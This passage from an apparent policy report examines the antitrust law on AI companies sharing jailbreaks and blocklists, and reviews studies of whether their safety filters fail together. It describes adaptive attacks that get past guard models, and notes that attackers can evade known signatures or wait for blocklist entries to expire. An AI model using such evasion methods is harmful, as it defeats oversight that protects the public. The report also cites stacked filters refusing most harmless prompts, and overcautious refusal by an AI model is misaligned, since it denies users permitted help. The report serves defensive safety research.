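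Joint development can also remove the incentive to improve. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to develop pollution controls together and share the patents for free. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to hold back progress, since no company could gain an advantage by being first. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies that maintained one filter together might similarly have little reason to build a better one.

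A shared list of refused customers is legally riskiest when the customers are competitors, which is likely with adversarial distillation. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs. The Guild argued that it was fighting piracy, but the Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying were unlawful too. By that reasoning, proof that a start-up had copied Claude would not entitle Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree to cut it off, though each could decide to do so independently after reading the same evidence.

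Antitrust law gives less help to a listed customer who competes with nobody. If every company mistakenly refused to serve a small laboratory, the laboratory would have to show under the rule of reason that the refusals harmed competition in a market, not only its own work. It would probably fail unless the list affected many such customers. The performers in *Dangaard v. Instagram*, by contrast, alleged that the list had favoured a competing business.

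The closest case to AI companies agreeing to refuse a kind of request is one in which a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to give insurers the X-rays they asked for when checking claims. The dentists said insurers might misuse the X-rays and deny patients proper treatment. In 1986 the Supreme Court found the agreement illegal under the rule of reason, because it withheld a service that customers wanted and that dentists would otherwise have competed to provide. An agreement among AI companies to refuse help with nerve agents is easier to defend, since there is hardly any lawful market for such help. An agreement to refuse help with penetration testing, in which security firms attack a client's systems with permission, would look much more like the dentists' agreement.

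Competition law can also limit how a group excludes competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, whose rules let newspapers keep their local competitors out of the news service. The FMF's members are all large companies. The more useful their exchange of jailbreaks becomes, the stronger a complaint from an excluded start-up would be. The FMF therefore has a legal reason as well as a security reason to let others in.

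### European law

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement by proving that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

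In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's highest court considered a Spanish register in which banks shared information about borrowers' debts. It held that such a register generally does not restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify each other through the register, and all lenders can join on equal terms. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and a jailbreak report often has to name the affected model, so the FMF's exchange doesn't fit these conditions well. But the exchange involves far less commercial information than a credit register. An American exemption would not bind European authorities, so a worldwide pool would have to comply with both American and European law.

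### When security companies block their rivals

Enigma Software and Malwarebytes both sell programs that remove unwanted software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began blocking Enigma's programs as "potentially unwanted". Enigma sued for false advertising and interference with its business, but not under the Sherman Act. A federal court dismissed the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that give users tools for filtering objectionable material.

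An appeals court reversed that decision in 2019. It held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2023 the appeals court also let Enigma pursue its false advertising claim. Malwarebytes had called Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat", which are claims a court can check, whereas "potentially unwanted" was only an opinion. The court did not decide in either ruling whether Malwarebytes had acted for anticompetitive reasons.

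*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* concerned one company's own blocklist. On a shared list, one company's accusation could reach every member's customers. If company A labels a start-up's accounts a "distillation attack" and company B repeats the label to others without checking it, both might have to defend the accusation. B would be safer if A described the traffic and let B judge it.

NSS Labs, the testing firm where Frei worked, sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization in 2018. The organisation's members, which included many antivirus companies, had adopted a standard for testing security products. NSS Labs alleged that companies had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow it. The defendants cited a law under which courts judge standards bodies by the rule of reason. The Justice Department told the court that whether this law covered the organisation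 depended on facts not yet established.

NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and dropped the rest of the case in 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. AI companies face a similar question if they agree on a minimum safeguard standard. They can write and recommend one fairly safely, as long as nothing in it is designed to exclude a rival. Agreeing to boycott developers who don't follow it would be much riskier.

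### Existing protection for sharing threat information

In April 2014, the Justice Department and FTC issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* to reassure companies that wanted to exchange information about cyberattacks. The agencies promised to judge such exchanges by the rule of reason and described them as "highly unlikely" to reduce competition. They gave malware signatures and the internet addresses behind an attack as examples of information that is safe to share because it is technical, unlike prices or business plans. They also cited earlier Justice Department letters that approved exchanges about the Year 2000 computer problem but warned companies not to use the exchanges as cover for agreeing to avoid certain suppliers.

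The 2014 statement still stands, although in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on how competitors may work together. A footnote to the Justice Department and FTC's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* confirms that the agencies stand by the statement, and the Justice Department's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page still lists it. However, the statement concerns cyber threats, and the agencies have issued no equivalent for AI.

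Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law if they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section, the Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans. A list of accounts suspected of distillation might therefore fall outside this protection.

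The Act probably covers some attacks on AI systems but not others. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may harm an information system or the data on it, and it excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. Instructions hidden in a web page to make an AI agent leak files fit this definition well. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen doesn't harm an information system or its data, and may only have broken the terms of service. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI companies, but recommends that Congress make this explicit.

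The Act was in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, lasts only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants free-speech restrictions on the government's cybersecurity agency in return for a long renewal. If the Act lapses again, exchanges made while it was in force will stay protected, but new ones won't be.

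The withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines probably matters less to AI companies than it might seem. The guidelines included a "safety zone" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone, but only if the members together held no more than 20% of the market. The FMF's members would almost certainly have exceeded that share. The companies did lose a general explanation of how the agencies think.

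On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what the replacement guidance should cover, and the Justice Department (2026) listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

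### The Senate bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an antitrust exemption for AI. It covers six kinds of risk: substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons; theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security; disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over AI; AI that improves itself in dangerous ways; and certain kinds of unauthorised access. The bill would not cover a jailbreak that only produces hateful jokes.

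The bill's sharing provision would let companies exchange "information or assistance" about these risks. Assistance includes software and data, so one company could give another an example of an attack, a signature or a complete classifier. The provision would not permit boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of price information. But unlike the 2015 Act, it doesn't rule out exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans, so companies could more easily share information about suspicious accounts.

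A separate coordination provision would go further by letting companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI, provided they first give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. An agreement to limit "use" could require every company to refuse a certain kind of request. It might even require them to refuse a common list of customers, because the bill's ban on boycotts applies only to the sharing provision. Courts might read the coordination provision more narrowly. How the notice requirement would work for a live blocklist that changes every few minutes is also unclear. One notice might cover the whole list, or the companies might need a new one each time they extend the list to another kind of customer.

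The department would have to keep these notices from the public. If every company refused someone, that person might therefore never learn that the companies had agreed to do so. This is close to what Douek feared in her writing about content cartels.

Companies that used the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose. That could be hard to prove with distillation, because a company that stops a rival from copying its model also protects its sales. Recipients of shared material would need internal controls to prevent its use for anything else.

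Under the bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that would otherwise break antitrust law, even if the companies proved their good faith. The Attorney General would have to show that the arrangement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. In principle, the government could argue that a mandatory common filter had made every company vulnerable to the same attack. It would need evidence of how often the companies' safeguards fail together, and almost no such evidence exists for frontier models. Competitors and customers could not use this provision in their own lawsuits.

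Representative Bob Latta had earlier proposed narrower wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would have protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, whereas S. 5105 also protects the agreement itself. Latta then introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the House on the same day as the Senate bill, with eight cosponsors from both parties. Unless Congress passes one of the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation in the new Congress.

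### Whether companies need an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that legal uncertainty is holding back safety work. It was written by supporters of the bill who helped to shape it through the Law Reform Institute. According to the article, researchers who find a flaw affecting several companies need to call their counterparts quickly, but company lawyers can't approve this without a long review. The Justice Department can give an opinion on a planned collaboration, but this often takes months. Another law reduces the damages that members of a registered research venture might have to pay, but it requires more formal arrangements than researchers usually make. Small companies can least afford the legal advice.

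The article's best evidence is the testimony to Congress by Meserole of the FMF. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. This fits the earlier reports that three members were sharing information to detect distillation, and suggests that the law has deterred joint action more than information sharing. Members have already shared repositories of jailbreaks. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but their caution is understandable because a joint response could turn into a boycott of competitors.

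Just Security accepts that sharing some information about AI risks is presumably legal already, but calls for legislation because agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Senator Schiff's office makes a similar case in its summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which says that existing law protects the sharing of information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats.

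Other lawyers think existing law is good enough. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Evan Miller of the law firm V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November 2026, for *AI & Antitrust*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. The question was about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is legally much harder than sharing jailbreaks. If most of the panel saw no need for an exemption there, they would presumably see even less need for one to share jailbreaks.

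Some critics say an exemption would protect the largest companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A "moat" is business slang for something that keeps competitors away. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he supports new guidance and opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

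These objections are strongest against the bill's coordination provision. Leading companies that agree to delay new models may keep their lead and face less pressure to spend, whereas a start-up that receives a warning about a jailbreak becomes better able to compete. Congress could answer much of the criticism by passing the sharing provision without the coordination provision. The lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic*, over an alleged AI slowdown, also concerns coordination more than sharing. An agreed slowdown holds a product back, but a company that fixes a jailbreak still offers its model to everyone. Still, the case shows that private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think, and companies may worry that records of their safety meetings will be used against them.

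### Sharing facts and deciding separately

Competition law and the evidence on brittleness both favour much the same arrangement, in which companies share examples of attacks and each decides how to respond. This carries the least legal risk and makes the companies most likely to keep filters with different weaknesses. The legal risk rises if they promise to act on each other's verdicts, and one wrong entry can then shut someone out of every participating company's services.

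A record of whether company B did its own test of company A's jailbreak would help other companies judge the entry. It would also help B in court, as evidence that B made an independent decision.

Antitrust law deals with agreements and their effect on competition, and doesn't protect diversity among safeguards as such. Filters can become alike without any agreement, as they have among the Cloudflare customers who rely on Llama Guard. Frontier developers could independently buy the same classifier or copy whatever the most respected company blocks. Courts would probably find both legal, but an attacker would benefit just as much as if the companies had agreed to use the same filters.

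Competition law could even discourage companies from agreeing to keep their safeguards different. If two companies agreed that one would rely on a certain type of filter and the other would avoid it, their safeguards would be less likely to fail together. But the companies would also be agreeing on how to design competing products, which their lawyers might not allow. It would be legally safer to let an outside tester publish how often their filters miss the same attacks, and then each company could decide on its own whether to change.

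S. 5105 would weaken current law's preference for sharing facts. Its sharing provision treats a finished classifier the same as a single attack example, so companies would have less legal reason to share only facts. They would still have other reasons, such as keeping control of their false positives, but would have to weigh those against the convenience of installing a ready-made filter.

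## Whether knowledge can be pooled without a common filter

Companies that share examples of attacks but build their own detectors avoid running the same filter. This variety protects them only if their detectors miss different attacks. Two detectors that work in different ways could still fail on the same requests, as could two detectors that separate teams train on the same shared examples.

### Seven safeguards around one model

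Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards that look different also fail differently. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and repeated the tests on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. The seven were:

- a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable;
- a statistical check for odd-looking text;
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses;
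- two probes, which read the protected model's internal numbers at different depths;
- an instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests;
- a system that runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority response.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each safeguard, an automated attack that took account of how it worked searched for prompts that would get past it. They ran every search three times. They then used three measures of overlap, which earlier work had tended to confuse:

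| What the test compares | What stays the same | Whom it concerns most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard | The request, while the attacker adapts the wording to each safeguard | Companies facing an attacker who adapts to each of them |
| Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt | The exact prompt | Companies facing an attacker who reuses one jailbreak |
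| What gets through the assembled stack | Nothing, since the attacker targets all the layers at once | A company that runs several layers |

The last column applies the measures to pooling, which the study did not cover. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

For the first measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much agreement to expect from the attack alone by running it repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards. The sets of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.62, but by 0.026 at most, much less than the uncertainty in the measurements. No pair could therefore be distinguished from two runs of the same attack.

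The safeguards still didn't fail independently, since that would give correlations near zero. Some requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers allowed for each request's difficulty on the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of it. Difficulty explained only 34% on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on so few requests that the researchers couldn't establish a stable baseline for comparing pairs.

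Companies can't remove this kind of overlap by writing their filters separately. But the filters protect different models, and a request that is easy on one model may be hard on another. The seven safeguards in the study all protected the same model, so the study may overstate how closely a request's difficulty at one company would match its difficulty at another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts to see whether they failed on the same ones. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven let the model's own answer through on nearly every prompt, while the guard model blocked 786. Comparing filters therefore also requires running the prompts with no filter, because otherwise two useless filters will look like two filters with a shared blind spot.

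The combined safeguards did worse than predicted from testing each one separately. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let through 57% of attacks, compared with a predicted 47%. The best of the six let through 65% by itself. The full stack of seven let through about 2%, hardly better than the 3% for the guard model alone. It also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that none of the safeguards had refused in separate tests.

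A second kind of attack, in which a language model read each reply and rewrote its own prompt, got past even the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original attack. The second attack typically tried only 24 prompts per request, while the original tried 720. A company that tested its detectors against only one kind of attack could easily misjudge which detector to rely on.

Both models are small and several years old, and all the attacks were single messages. An automated grader produced most of the labels, and one of the researchers checked a sample. The method stops working when a safeguard almost never fails, because there are too few failures to compare. Those are the safeguards frontier companies most want to know about. Apart from the two probes, the safeguards shared no training data, so the study can't show whether pooled examples make detectors more alike.

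### Detectors that look at different things

Two language models used as filters may share more weaknesses than a language model and a list of fixed rules do. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take on a computer, 560 of which a filter should block. One filter used 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models from several companies.

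| Pair of filters | Harmful actions each one missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models in the table came from the same company, but pairing models from different companies helped little. Where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered, pairs from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company.

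This suggests that a pooled list of signatures could add more to a company's own classifier than a pooled classifier would, even if the signatures catch fewer attacks on their own. But nobody was trying to evade the filters in Yang's test, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write attacks that avoid them. The text patterns also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection they had not been designed for.

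Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve a combination of filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the pattern filter missed 20% fewer harmful actions, but it caught no more of the actions that any group of three language models had missed. A company choosing what to take from a pool should therefore test each item together with the filters it already runs.

Probes are another source of variety, even when the training data is shared. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, each a language model. All three learned from the same exchanges. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the better classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the better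 classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it took much less computation.

The comparison used a fixed set of attacks on one company's model, and the researchers set the detectors' weights using the same attacks they tested on. Still, the result is encouraging for companies that share examples. Because a probe works on only one model, five companies that trained probes on the same pooled jailbreaks would at least have detectors reading five different models.

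Classifiers built from language models may be growing more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or base architecture, and that this agreement is higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Neither paper measured jailbreak filters, but companies' classifiers could become less varied if companies build them from their newest models.

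### Training separate detectors on the same examples

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes models fail together. They trained some groups of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. The data came from loan files and the US census, and the models in each group predicted different things about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance.

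Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than the other groups did. Average accuracy was almost identical across the groups, so testing each model separately would have missed the difference. However, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed, and the two arrangements became more alike as the datasets grew.

The type of model also affects how similar models' mistakes are. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types on the same data. On images, two networks of the same type made very similar mistakes, but these were only weakly related to the mistakes of other types. Among language models trained to classify financial news, correlations between mistakes were more widespread, which the researchers attribute to the models' similar designs. The tests were small, with only 2,000 training images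 per dataset.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why models trained on the same dataset fail together. If the dataset contains no example of a rare case, all the models may get that case wrong, however often their developers retrain them. Sometimes the data is adequate, but random choices made during training lead one model to the wrong answer. Another model trained on the same data with different random choices may get it right.

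A calculation shows how missing data affects a pool of jailbreaks. Suppose one kind of jailbreak makes up 0.1% of all attacks, and a detector learns to stop it after seeing one example. Each of five companies collects a random sample of 1,000 attacks.

| | Each trains on its own 1,000 | Each trains on the pooled 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company has no example | 37% | 0.7% |
| Chance that at least one company has no example | 90% | 0.7% |
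| Chance that all five have no example | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Pooling protects each company much better without making it more likely that all five are unprepared. In both columns, all five are unprepared only if none of the 5,000 attacks is of the rare kind. This is a strong argument for sharing examples, although it rests on favorable assumptions. One example may not be enough to prepare a company, companies may all collect the same popular jailbreaks, and a determined attacker will look for a kind that nobody has recorded.

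Cohen and colleagues also discuss dividing a dataset instead of sharing all of it. In theory, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on everything and used twice. But each model learns from less data, and a company that left some known jailbreaks out of its training would be more exposed to them, which would help an attacker who needs only one company to fail.

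For errors that come from chance in training, the researchers proved a limit on how often several detectors fail together. Let *q* be the probability that one detector gets a particular prompt wrong. Let ρ be the highest probability that new training data would change a detector's verdict while the random choices stayed the same. If *q* is below one half, the probability that *k* detectors trained on the same data all get the prompt wrong is at most

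(2*q* + √ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>

This limit holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. With *q* at 5%, ρ at 1% and three detectors, the limit is 0.8% for at least 90% of training sets. If the detectors failed independently, all three would fail only about 0.01% of the time, so the guarantee is fairly loose. Training methods stable enough to achieve a low ρ also need much more data.

Developers can also deliberately try to make detectors differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention established methods from other areas of machine learning, such as varying the training data or type of model, or penalising models during training when they agree. Cohen and colleagues leave for future work a training method that directly penalises shared errors, and there is little evidence on how well this would work for jailbreak detectors. Cohen and colleagues also warn that disagreement alone has no value,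 because a detector can differ from the others by making new mistakes. Rival companies would also need to share their detectors' verdicts, since a company can't penalise agreement with a competitor's detector without seeing them.

Companies can preserve some variety more easily by sharing examples without attaching one company's labels. In work by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, digit classifiers became easier to break as a group after learning from a single teacher's labels. If every company adopted company A's judgment of which prompts are harmful, their detectors might all learn A's mistakes.

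### A detector that each company keeps to itself

A company can contribute every jailbreak it finds and still keep one detector private. A probe would be a natural choice for this detector. Attackers then can't practise against it at another company, and a flaw in a pooled filter is less likely to leave the company unprotected.

The company has to pay for the detector itself, and the detector may also block more honest users. If a pooled filter and a private one each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block between 0.5% and 1%. The total is highest when the filters make different mistakes, so the variety that helps them stop more attacks can also lead them to block more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging two detectors' scores and setting one threshold for the result, which kept false positives at the chosen level.

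A private detector may also add nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of four pairs of safeguards as a complete system, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

### Who may add entries

If only a few trusted companies can add to a shared database, it will contain fewer careless or planted entries. But it will also miss attacks that smaller developers and outside researchers find first. A closed group of large companies is also more exposed to complaints under competition law.

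The rule on who may contribute can be looser for examples, which members test themselves, than for a live blocklist. The operator could let almost anyone submit examples but restrict who can activate a block. A newcomer's entry might stay inactive until two established members had reproduced the attack.

This would slow down urgent warnings, so the operator could send them to every member at once, marked as untested, while the checks continued. The operator would also need to watch established members, since a trusted company can make a mistake or have its account stolen.

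### Where an entry came from and when it expires

A useful record of origin would state who found the attack, on which model and date, and who has reproduced it since. The record would show which members had checked the entry themselves. If someone broke into a member's account, the operator could also use these records to find and suspend everything that account had added.

A record that names the model whose safeguards failed exposes a company's weaknesses to competitors and may later become evidence in court. The database operator could hide the contributor's name from other members and keep it in a separate log, but members would then have less information for judging an entry's reliability.

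Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Suppose a list gains 1,000 entries a year, ten of them wrong, and nobody removes any. After five years it has 50 wrong entries. If each entry instead lapses after a year unless a reviewer renews it, and reviewers reject 80% of the wrong ones at each renewal, about 12 remain. If reviewers keep renewing the wrong entries they missed the first time, 18 remain. Either way, they have to check nearly 4,000 old entries in the fifth year.

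Expiry can also let old attacks work again, because an attacker could wait for an entry to lapse. The operator could let the block expire but keep the example for the permanent tests suggested earlier. A short expiry date makes more sense for a list of suspicious accounts, where the main danger is an unfair entry that nobody revisits.

### Advisory matches

A binding match makes every member refuse the request, while an advisory one, as in GIFCT's database, leaves the decision to each member. Advisory matches limit the spread of mistakes and the legal risk, but they protect people only if somebody acts on them.

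In Yang's results, one language model referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking or allowing them. The model missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if reviewers would have stopped all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reviewed them. A company that counts every advisory match as a successful defence could badly overestimate how safe it is, especially if it has few reviewers.

A company could also use matches automatically without letting them alone decide whether to block a prompt. For example, it might normally block a prompt when its own classifier gives a 90% probability of harm, but lower the threshold to 60% for prompts that match a shared signature. A wrong signature would then block only prompts that the classifier had scored at 60% or higher. But a new kind of jailbreak might score below 60% and get through despite the match. To address this, members could let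 a match block a prompt by itself only for a short list of attacks that several of them have reproduced and that have almost no innocent use.

### A joint audit of two companies

Two companies can find out whether their detectors really differ by running the same attacks and comparing the results. Suppose an outside tester sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts to companies A and B on the same day, and the results are:

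| | B blocks | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 912 | 28 | 940 |
| A fails | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the safeguards failed independently, both would fail on 6% × 5% of the prompts, or three. They fail together on 22, over seven times as many. By the joint-failure formula given earlier, the correlation is about 0.37. Company B stops 38 of the 60 prompts that get past A, whereas an independent safeguard would have stopped 57. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, since independent safeguards would produce seven or more joint failures less than 3% of the time.

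The tester then has to check whether the detectors are the cause. Suppose the tester also runs every prompt with both companies' filters off, and finds 100 prompts that regularly get harmful answers from both models.

| Prompts | A fails | B fails | Expected joint failures | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that regularly work without filters | 48 | 40 | 19.2 | 22 |
| 900 others | 12 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

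Within each group, the expected number assumes that the two companies fail independently. Adding the groups gives about 19 expected joint failures, up from the original estimate of three. The difficulty of the prompts therefore explains 16 of the 19 failures above that original estimate, and the remaining three could easily be chance. The companies would have little evidence that their filters share blind spots, but an attacker could still use the 22 prompts that beat both filters, whatever the cause.

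If the second table had instead shown many more joint failures than expected, the companies could look for a common cause, such as a pooled dataset or a shared base model. They might then replace one filter with a different type and repeat the audit.

Attacks that have already beaten a third company's safeguards would make better test prompts than a mixture of A's and B's own past failures, because prompts chosen for having beaten only one of the two would make their safeguards look more different than they are. The prompts also have to beat each company's safeguards fairly often, or the test would need far more of them, as the earlier calculation showed.

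The same company may get different results when the test is repeated, because models' answers vary. If A failed on 60 prompts in each of two runs but only 45 were the same, 45 would be a more realistic upper limit than 60 for its overlap with B. The tester should also send harmless prompts, to count how many honest users both companies would turn away. These tests only require A and B to give the tester their results and the records of which layer stopped each prompt, so neither has to show the other its detector.
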